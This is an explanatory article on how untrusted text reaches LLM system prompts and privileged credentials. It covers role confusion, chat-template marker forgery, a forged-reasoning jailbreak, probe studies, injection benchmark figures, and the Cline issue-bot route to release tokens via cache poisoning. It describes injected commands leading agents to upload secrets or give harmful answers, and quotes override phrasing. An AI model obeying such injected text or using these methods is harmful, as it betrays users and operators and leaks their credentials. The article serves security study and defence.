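# How untrusted input reaches system prompts and administrator credentials in LLM applications

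## Trust boundaries in an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. An LLM application is ordinary software built around such a model, such as a customer-service chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that sorts a company's email. The operator, the person or organisation that builds or deploys the application, writes standing instructions for the model and often connects it to tools, which are functions that search the web, query a database or send a message. A model with tools is an agent, which means it can take actions as well as produce text.

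An LLM application handles text from people with different levels of authority. The operator sets the rules, a customer may make requests within those rules, and a stranger whose web page the model reads has no authority to instruct it. A trust boundary is the point where text or a request from someone with less authority enters a part of the system that acts with more. Two trust boundaries matter most. One separates the operator's instructions from everything else the model reads. The other separates the person making a request from the credential, which is the key or token the application's code uses to open a database or mailbox. Each boundary leads into a privileged context, which is any place where text or a request gains more authority than the person it came from has.

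### The path of one request

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can search their mail and query the finance database, and an employee asks it which supplier invoices are overdue. The assistant works in a standard way.

The operator writes the system message in advance. This message opens the conversation, and its instructions rank above what users type. Here, it might tell the model to answer finance questions and never to start a payment. The application sends the model the system message, a list of the tools with each one's name, description and argument format, and the employee's question.

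The model cannot search a mailbox itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own". It returns a structured request with the name of a tool and a set of arguments, for example a mail search for the word "invoice". The operator's code runs the search and adds the output to the conversation as a tool result. The code then resends the original messages, along with the model's request and the result, and the model either requests another tool or writes its answer. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and the operator's program only reads the outcome.

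The code must present a credential to the mail server to open a mailbox, and the operator can choose between two kinds. A user-scoped credential allows only what the agent's user may do. A service credential belongs to the application itself and gives access to more than any single employee has, perhaps to every mailbox in the company. The model's request doesn't show which credential the code will use.

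What comes back from the mailbox is largely text by outsiders. Anyone who knows the employee's address can put words into that tool result.

| Step | Who wrote it | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| System message and tool list | The operator | The operator's |
| User's message | The employee, plus the author of anything the employee pasted in | The employee's |
| Proposed tool call | The model, from everything it has read so far | None of its own |
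| Code that runs the call | The operator's programmers | Whatever the credential permits |
| Tool result | Whoever wrote the emails or database rows | None, unless the operator or user delegates some |

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's tool call is only a proposal rather than a decision. The surrounding system must still establish who is making the request and decide whether to allow it. A valid credential is not enough, because it shows the mail server only that a known program is calling, and a typical permission to send email does not specify a recipient or purpose. They propose per-call authorization, in which the system decides each time whether this requester may make this call with these argument values.

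### How text gains the authority of instructions

Model providers try to rank the different texts by authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, assigns every message a role: "system" for the company itself, "developer" for the operator, "user", "assistant" for the model's own output, and "tool". (Many other providers have no developer role and put the operator's instructions in the system message.) When instructions conflict, the company's take precedence over the operator's, and the operator's over the user's. Tool results, quoted text, images and attached files have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. Users and operators can delegate some authority to such material, often implicitly. For example, a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it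 to follow the project's README file.

A role records where the application placed a text, which doesn't always show who wrote it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with an email and pastes in an article on productivity. The last line of the pasted text tells the assistant to search the user's mail for a sensitive identifier and forward any matches to an outside address. Because that line is in the user's message, it carries the user's authority, and the model is supposed to notice that it is out of place and ask the user about it. Operators can make the same mistake on a larger scale by including a customer's comment or a web page in their own instructions. OpenAI advises them to put such material in specially marked blocks or a structured format such as JSON, and acknowledges that otherwise it can be "extremely difficult" for the model to distinguish an attacker's instructions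 from the operator's.

An LLM has no independent record of where each part of its input came from. Software converts messages from all sources into a single sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Labels for the roles go into the same sequence, and training teaches the model to give them weight. But as Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM agents security duality*, a standard model has no built-in, verifiable notion of privilege.

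Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions the text's author had no right to give. It is direct if the user types it. In two examples from OpenAI, a customer tells a car-sales bot to disregard its instructions and sell a car for $1, and a ninth-grade pupil demands the full solution from a maths tutor bot that has been told to give only hints. Prompt injection is indirect if it arrives in other content the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve the candidate. The applicant needs no direct access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's own software passes the line to the model.

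An instruction from an untrusted source is not always an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe on a website. The agent should obey the oven temperature given there. The paper therefore counts an action as an indirect injection only if an unauthenticated source supplied an instruction that led to it and the action does not serve the user's task. An email that makes a summarising agent send customer data to an outsider meets both conditions, while the oven temperature meets only the first. This seems a better definition than "any command in outside text", but it is hard to apply, because a defender has to know which text caused an action and what the user wanted done.

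SQL injection is a similar, older problem in web programming. Applications query databases in a language called SQL, and an attacker can type a fragment of SQL into a web form, for example in the name field. If a careless application pastes the field into its query, the database runs the fragment as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the value separately, so the database engine never parses the value as a command and only looks it up as a name.

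David C argues that prompt injection has no cure equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database engine executes commands separately from storing or comparing data, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. An operator can mark which text is data, train the model to prefer the real instructions, or scan for injection attempts. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but the model itself still doesn't separate instructions from data. The conclusion is that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, though this describes current models and doesn't prove anything about future ones. Operators still have no guarantee of protection, so they have to plan for a successful attack when they design an application.

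### How requests gain the authority of a credential

A system can keep instructions and data perfectly separate and still hand over something it shouldn't. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on which language features people used to a file in SYSX, so the programmers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing.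 The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user typed a file name where a file name belonged, so nothing was injected. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each one inadequate. The compiler can't reject files in other directories, since users have good reasons to send output there. It can't reject every file in SYSX, because somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Checking only for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler got its licence.

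According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not express which one it meant to use for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that is led by someone who lacks that authority to use it on their behalf. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could open the debugging file with its user's rights and the statistics file with its own. Some other applications soon turned out to need more than two hats. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, where the user gives the program an object that both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no such object to give the compiler.

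Replace the compiler with an agent and the parts line up fairly well. The service credential is the home files licence, and the arguments of the tool call are the file name. Siu and colleagues state the condition formally. They describe a system's permissions as a graph whose nodes are users, agents, databases and so on, and whose set of edges is R, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target on a user's behalf and

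(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

In one example, a logged-in employee, whose identity is not in doubt, asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The employee has no permission for the human-resources database, so (employee, HR database) ∉ R. The agent has permission because it also performs administrative tasks, so (agent, HR database) ∈ R. If the agent runs the query with its own credential, the database accepts the credential and returns everyone's pay. The code did not check the employee's own permission at the time of the query. If it had presented a user-scoped credential, the database would have refused the query.

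### One failure without the other, and both at once

Xu and colleagues distinguish two failures, "instruction boundary collapse" and "authority amplification via tools". Either can cause harm alone. A pupil who persuades an LLM maths tutor to give the solution has overridden the operator's instructions without using any credentials. An employee can get the salary list just by asking for it if the application retrieves it with administrator credentials.

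When an agent reads outside text and also holds a powerful credential, the text can influence how the agent uses the credential. Surapani and colleagues trace a path from outside text to a payment. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an attacker's text, which requests a side effect such as a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction that the user authorized only reading. The finance agent's tool presents a valid credential. The payment service authenticates the caller and makes the payment because it has no way to detect that a stranger's email triggered the request.

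Hardy's compiler was predictable, but an agent's choice of action depends on its prompt and can vary from one run to the next, as Surapani and colleagues note. The authority an agent uses is also spread across users, operators, other agents and services. The hostile request may be inside a document rather than come from whoever called the program.

The literature does not agree on whether an indirect injection is itself a confused-deputy attack. Surapani and colleagues treat it as one, and David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Under the condition from Siu and colleagues, it often isn't. The owner of the inbox may be fully entitled to forward mail or pay a supplier, in which case (user, target) ∈ R and the condition fails, even though the attacker has no rights. The distinction matters in practice because replacing a service credential with a user-scoped one stops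 the salary request, but does not stop an injected email from using the employee's own rights to harm the employee. David C relays a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. This would cover both cases, but would leave an agent that reads mail from anyone with very little it may do.

Siu and colleagues account for both failures with four properties that every action of an agent must satisfy. Task alignment means that the agent's overall course of action pursues a permitted objective that the user asked for. Action alignment means that each single action serves that objective. Source authorization means that the instructions behind an action come from authenticated sources, with an exception for outside text, like the recipe, when the resulting action serves the task. Data isolation means that information flows only where the permission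 graph allows. They claim that the attacks documented in the 87 papers they analysed each break at least one of these properties, but not that the list is complete.

The salary request fits the scheme a little awkwardly. Siu and colleagues classify it under source authorization, but their formula for that property tests only whether the source is authenticated, and the employee is authenticated. Data isolation fits the request more naturally, because the figures flow to someone with no permission to see them.

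Checking for an injection is also much harder than checking for a confused deputy in Siu and colleagues' narrow sense. To recognise an injection, a defender must work out which text caused the model's action, which they call an open problem in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. The defender must then judge whether the action served the task. Defenders usually leave that judgement to another language model, which an attacker may also be able to fool. The salary check needs only the employee's identity and a list of who may read what, and databases and operating systems have kept such lists for decades.

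## How models tell the operator's instructions from other text

The code that runs an LLM application fetches each piece of text itself, so it can identify where the text came from. Role labels are meant to pass that information to the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these labels influence a model internally. In the models they examined, the labels had surprisingly little influence, often less than a passage's style, its position, or a bare statement about who wrote it.

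### Role tags and reserved tokens

Role labels began as a formatting trick. In 2020 GPT-3 might answer a question with another question, because it continued whatever text it received. People got answers by laying the exchange out like a script, with a speaker's name before each line. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026) describes how ChatGPT replaced these names in 2022 with role tags, which software inserts and users cannot edit. Providers later added a tag for tool results and another for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

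A chat template turns a list of messages into one string. It places each message's content between a marker that opens the role and a marker that closes it. A tokenizer then converts the string into a list of integers, one per token. Most templates build their markers from reserved tokens, which are entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary that ordinary text should never produce.

Suppose an attacker sends an email containing the exact characters that close a tool result, followed by the characters that open a system message. If the application joins everything into one string and then tokenizes it with reserved tokens switched on, the email's markers become the same integers as the template's own. The model then receives a tool result that ends early, followed by what looks like a message from the operator.

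The remedy is to tokenise the content of each message separately, with reserved tokens switched off, and then put the real markers around it. The copied marker then becomes a few ordinary tokens, such as a bracket, a word and another bracket. Ye and colleagues give this as an example of how a provider can neutralise a tag that someone types into a chat. It works like a parameterised database query and is just as dependable at keeping out reserved tokens, since no wording of the email can produce one. But the model still reads the ordinary tokens, which still resemble a marker.

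### Forged markers in tool results

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, tests how much forged markers help an attacker by comparing attacks with and without them. The attacker can write into one tool result but cannot see the user's request or the operator's instructions. The plain attack is a command with a preamble that tells the model to disregard what came before. The ChatInject attack uses the same words but adds markers in the target model's format, so that the preamble appears to come from the operator and the command from the user.

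A second pair of attacks used a fake conversation. GPT-4.1 wrote seven turns in which a "user" and an "assistant" come to agree that the attacker's request is a necessary step. Chang and colleagues put the conversation into the tool result, as plain text in one attack and with a forged marker around each turn in the other.

The attacks targeted simulated agents with tools in two benchmarks. InjecAgent covers direct harm and data theft, and the parts of AgentDojo used cover Slack, travel booking and banking. On AgentDojo, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step of the attacker's task. The table gives averages over six models with public templates: Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok-2.

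| Attack in the tool result | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Command as plain text | 15% | 5% |
| Command with forged markers | 46% | 32% |
| Fake conversation as plain text | 8% | 20% |
| Fake conversation with forged markers | 52% | 39% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On InjecAgent, forged markers raised the attack success rate from 0% to 57% for GLM-4.5, but only from 0% to 14% for gpt-oss-120b. Grok-2's rate on that benchmark hardly changed, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the weak role markers in its template.

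These attacks went through hosted services, whose software may have converted the forged markers into reserved tokens. Two tests suggest that the attack doesn't depend on this conversion. In the first, Chang and colleagues changed a random tenth of the characters in the markers, so that most of the markers could no longer match a reserved token. The success rate fell somewhat but stayed above that of the plain-text attacks on all three models they tried. In the second, they used one model's markers against other models. On InjecAgent, Qwen3's markers raised the average success rate against GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 30%. The templates of those three models are secret, but the models probably process Qwen3's markers as ordinary text rather than reserved tokens.

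This tolerance had a limit. When Chang and colleagues replaced the characters with look-alikes from other alphabets, success dropped back to about the plain-text level. The text looked almost the same to a person, but to the model it no longer resembled the template. Separate tokenisation therefore blocks exact forgeries but not approximate ones, and a filter that deletes known markers has the same weakness.

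The usual add-on defences also did poorly. Putting delimiters around tool results, warning the model about injections and repeating the user's request each left forged-marker attacks more successful than a plain-text attack with no defence. Two injection detectors cut the success rate, but they threw away the whole tool result whenever they flagged anything in it, so the agent often could not finish the user's task.

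### What the role probes measured

An agent that obeys a command in a web page may have misclassified the page's text as the user's, or it may have identified the source correctly and followed the command anyway. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues looked at activations, the numbers a network computes for each token at each layer.

They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped every passage in five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words in the five copies are identical, so any consistent difference between the activations has to come from the tag. They then trained a linear classifier, called a role probe, to recover the tag from the activations of a single token in the passage. For a token with activation vector *h*, the probe gives each role *r* the probability

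P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s),

where training sets the weights *w* and offsets *b*, and the sum runs over all the roles *s*. "Userness" is the probability for the user role, and the other roles have scores of the same kind. The probe never sees the tags' own tokens.

The first test used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, and the user's words scored 3%. When Ye and colleagues deleted every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%, although the probe had learned only the effect of tags. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

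They repeated the test of contradictory text and tags on four models, using 200 real conversations. This time human users had written the text and the false tag marked it as a tool result, which is roughly what happens when a model reads a command injected into a web page.

| Model | Userness with the correct user tag | Userness with a tool tag | Toolness with a tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
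| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tag moved the Userness score by only 3 to 12 points. If the tag alone determined the score, Userness under a tool tag would be close to zero.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist" in the model's internal representation. That seems to me to go further than their measurement supports, because a linear probe detects only the directions that separate the tags in neutral text. The model's activations might also encode the true tag elsewhere, where a different classifier could find it and further training could perhaps use it. The measurement does support the narrower finding that style produces the same internal signal as a tag, and more strongly.

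*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) later tested the probes as an injection detector by measuring how strongly untrusted text registered as system text in a Qwen and a Gemma model. The detector scored between 0.63 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, which is too weak to rely on alone.

### From misread roles to successful attacks

To test whether the misreading affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that should fail against any model that relies on the tags. They wrote a user message containing a harmful request and a paragraph that imitated the target model's chain of thought and concluded that the request was allowed. A model tends to act on its own reasoning without rechecking it, so text that it mistakes for its reasoning influences it more than anything a user could openly say.

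The forged-reasoning attack was tested on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, and the nano, mini and full versions of GPT-5. The 313 requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and another LLM judged whether each answer contained the harmful information. Without the forged reasoning, at most 4% of attacks worked. With it, the success rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

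The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When Ye and colleagues had an LLM rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose with the same argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing only the phrase "The user", which often opens that model's reasoning, lowered success from 61% to 42%. The full rewrite also lowered the forgeries' probe score for reasoning from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning scored 68%.

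Those figures concern a user who wants a forbidden answer. To test attacks on agents, Ye and colleagues hid a command in 100 Wikipedia pages and asked an agent to summarise each page. The agent could run shell commands, and the hidden command was to upload a file of secrets from its workspace. An attempt counted as a success even if the upload failed. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning beside the command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

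In the experiment closest to everyday prompt injection, which used no forged reasoning, Ye and colleagues kept one upload command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some variations stated that the user, or a tool, had written the command. Others copied message headers from the templates of 14 other models, or garbled such headers, and 30 controls made no claim about the source. Variations that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% for Userness. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the only model tested in this experiment, the attack worked 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

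Userness still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that each variation claimed. The fitted coefficient was 6.01, so a 0.1 rise in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6). This makes it less likely that the probe is only detecting which variations mention a user. The result doesn't prove that the misreading causes the obedience, because they changed the text, which can affect a model in several ways at once. Changing the activations directly while leaving the text alone would be a stronger test.

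### Position and the operator's message

The operator's instructions have no single style for an attacker to imitate, and the strongest cue for recognizing them was their position. Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message about 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, the untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system message scored about 5%.

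This partly protects the operator, whose message normally comes before tool results. But the score fell quickly with distance even when the system message was in its usual place, so a rule near the end of a long message may influence the model less than its author expects. An operator who pastes a stranger's text into the opening message also gives that text both the favourable position and the tag.

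On 160 prompts where the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction the model followed. Its accuracy was 0.74 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone.

### Training models to rank instructions

Providers train models to respect the ranking. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues compared LLM applications to a computer on which every program runs with full system privileges. They proposed training models to defer to the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conversations with conflicts between three levels of authority, first using examples of the right response and then rewards based on human preferences.

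Later work has added levels to the hierarchy and trained models against stronger attackers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels. The method trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses and gives more weight to violations near the top of the hierarchy, so letting a tool result override the provider's safety rules is penalized more than a minor breach lower down. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an LLM that searches for injections that work, and uses each successful injection to make the next model more resistant.

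Models learn to obey the system role even without special training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that their ordinary training data include huge numbers of recorded conversations in which the assistant nearly always does what the system message asks.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two things a model could learn. One is role perception, which means recognising that a command is in a tool result and has no authority, however the attacker phrases it. The other is recognising known attacks, such as requests to upload a file of secrets. Both produce good scores on a fixed test, but only role perception should carry over to new attacks.

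### Fixed tests and persistent attackers

The results of 2025 fit the second possibility. Frontier models of that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, scored almost perfectly on standard injection benchmarks, yet skilled people who could revise their attacks after each failure eventually succeeded nearly 100% of the time, according to Nasr and colleagues, as cited by Ye and colleagues. Developers may already have trained their models against the attacks in a fixed benchmark, but a human attacker can keep whatever almost worked and change the rest.

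Laboratories have since moved towards tests that let an attacker try repeatedly. Anthropic, for example, has tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each environment. Several laboratories also use attacks from contests run by the firm Gray Swan, in which people attack agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers an automated test with GPT-Red and a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the automated result for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below for Anthropic's models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, except those for the older Opus 4.6, which come from VentureBeat.

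| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, average over attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, average over attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
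| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures may come from tests with different attacks and safeguards, so the table is not a ranking of the companies. The improvement within each company is large. GPT-6 Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

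An attacker's chance of success depends on both the model and the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.21% per attempt, this is about 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks withstand every attempt while others fail after only a few. For Opus 4.6, at 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts near-certain success well before the 200th attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6%. More attempts still raise the chance of success, and someone who sends injected emails to thousands of inboxes gets thousands of attempts for very little money.

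Results also depend on the setting. The same model, Opus 4.6, blocked all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so an operator can't assume that a figure for one kind of agent applies to another.

### Whether training can be the boundary

The case for relying on training has become much stronger during 2026. In OpenAI's automated test, successful attacks fell eighteenfold from one model to the next. Ye and colleagues report that the forged-reasoning attack, which worked on every model they first tried, now mostly fails against the leading closed models. Their probes also covered only open-weight models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 may represent roles differently. A model may not need to perceive roles perfectly, either. If it can tell that uploading a password file has nothing to do with summarising a web page, it can refuse no matter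 who seems to be asking.

Ye and colleagues answer that a model that resists forged reasoning by rejecting anything that resembles it must also reject some of its own real reasoning. Similarly, a model that treats every upload as suspect will refuse some that the user wants, so the model decides what is allowed instead of the user. They believe newer models resist forged reasoning in this way, by detecting that a passage doesn't resemble their own reasoning, though they offer this as an impression and not a measurement.

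The more basic objection is that a success rate describes only particular attacks on particular tasks. The Gray Swan attacks used on GPT-6 Astra come from contests held in early 2026, before the model's release, so they are weak evidence of what a person could do after studying that model for a week. Even if a model had no failures in 129 randomly sampled scenarios, its true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

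A failure rate of a fraction of a percent may be acceptable for a chatbot that can only produce text, but an attacker needs to succeed only once against an agent that can move money or publish software. Training helps in both cases by making attacks rarer and more difficult. However, a permission check blocks a forbidden request every time, and no system card includes such a guarantee for a model.

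Better training also makes a mistake in the operator's own code more dangerous. A model that follows the system message more faithfully will also be more faithful to any untrusted text the application puts there, which is why *When Context Gets Root* calls correct labelling a security requirement.

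## Cline's issue bot and the route to its release credentials

Cline makes an open-source AI coding assistant. From 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, its code copied the title of each new public issue on its GitHub page into the task prompt of a bot that could run commands. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how anyone with a GitHub account could have used the bot to reach the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. Eight days after Khan made the flaw public, somebody used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised release.

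### The issue title in the task prompt

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code, and an issue is a bug report or request that any account holder can post there. Cline wanted an agent to respond first to each issue, so it used GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs called workflows on temporary machines when chosen events occur. Each new issue started a workflow that ran Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for using its coding agent on GitHub.

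Two of Cline's settings made the bot dangerous. Claude Code Action normally runs only for people with permission to change the project, but Cline let anyone trigger it. Cline also gave the bot tools to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

The prompt opened with Cline's instructions to act as a first responder. The workflow inserted the issue's number, title and author below them before it called the model. The person who opens an issue chooses its title.

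Cline's workflow inserted the issue title into the operator's task prompt, which was not necessarily the system message because Cline used the component's general prompt field. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists a related Anthropic component with separate fields for the task and the system prompt. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) treats text that a workflow inserts into the prompt as having a user's authority. The title therefore probably reached Claude in a user message. Cline wrote the rest of that message, so the title had the same role as Cline's instructions, and even a model that recognised every role correctly could not have used roles to tell them apart.

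Khan tested an attack on a copy of the project. The issue title was worded like a tool error and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. Installing a package can run a script written by its author, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code before it ran. Khan writes that every attempt worked but doesn't say how many there were.

### From the issue bot to the release job

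Cline had limited the bot's GitHub permissions so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident. The only other secret the bot held was Cline's key for using Claude.

Those permissions did not cover the build cache. Downloading a project's many outside packages for every build is slow, so GitHub Actions lets a job save a copy under a name, called a key, for later jobs to restore. At the time, any workflow that ran on the project's main branch could write to the same cache, even if it wasn't set up to use caching. GitHub's documentation for its code scanner describes the resulting attack, called cache poisoning, in which content planted by an unprivileged workflow can lead to code running in a privileged one.

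A job could not overwrite an existing cache entry, and the bot had no permission to delete one. But when a project's cache passes 10 GB, GitHub discards the entries that have gone unused longest. Since November 2025 it had done this immediately rather than once every 24 hours. An attacker running code in the bot's job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine entries, then save altered packages under the same keys.

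At about 2 a.m. UTC each night, a different workflow published a test version of Cline. It restored packages from the cache and held credentials for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions. A similar nightly job held a credential for npm, which distributes JavaScript packages. Code hidden in the restored packages would run inside these jobs and could read their credentials.

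Cline's nightly credentials could also publish production releases, which put those releases at risk even though the production release job did not use the cache. The two extension stores issue a token to a publisher, not for a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions of its command-line program.

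| Step | Boundary crossed | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow copies the title into the prompt | From a stranger's text to the operator's instructions | Separation of the title from the task |
| The model installs a package | From text to code running on the build machine | Limits on the tools and on who may start the bot |
| That code writes to the cache | From the issue job to the release job | Separate caches |
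| The release job runs the cached code | From a stranger's code to the publishing credentials | Fresh packages for release builds |
| A nightly token publishes a production version | From test users to all users | Separate publisher identities |

Khan reproduced only the first two steps on the copy of Cline's project, but had used the cache technique successfully in other disclosures. The release job resembles the compiler in Hardy's account of the confused deputy because it was authorized to publish and had no means of detecting that a stranger had supplied part of what it was running.

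### Ignored reports and a token that stayed valid

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email to Cline's security address. Khan then emailed a Cline developer on 8 January and sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January, but got no reply to either. After another email on 7 February, Khan received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Rizwan says Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes.

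The next day an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed the claim on to Cline. On 11 February Cline replied that it had revoked every earlier publishing token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the exposed token.

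Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release and added only an installation script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The official advisory, listed by OSV as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident as low severity, and Rizwan writes that OpenClaw posed no security risk.

That assessment seems too generous. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, written for the security firm StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) calls OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent because it runs permanently in the background with broad access to the machine. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but it affects only versions before 2026.1.29, and the script fetched the latest version. The attacker did little with the token, but could have used it to publish malware.

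### How the token was stolen

Later accounts often present the whole chain as fact. The grith.ai post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which LWN linked to under the same headline, states that the attacker got the npm token by injecting a prompt into an issue title. Wang and colleagues describe the incident in much the same way.

The bot was vulnerable, the nightly jobs shared its cache, and an unauthorised person had a working npm token by 17 February. There is also some evidence of cache poisoning. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly jobs failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as the trace of Cacheract, Khan's own open-source tool for demonstrating such attacks.

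The link between the issue bot and the published release is inferred. Khan writes that it is unclear whether the person who poisoned the cache came in through the bot, and calls the bot only the most obvious path. Khan also presumes that the same person published version 2.3.0. The failed jobs suggest that altered files reached them, but don't show which run leaked the token. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done and reports that someone used the token, but doesn't say how they got it. Neither account identifies a malicious issue title. The bot is still the most likely way in, because anyone could use it and it offered a route to the jobs that held the token.

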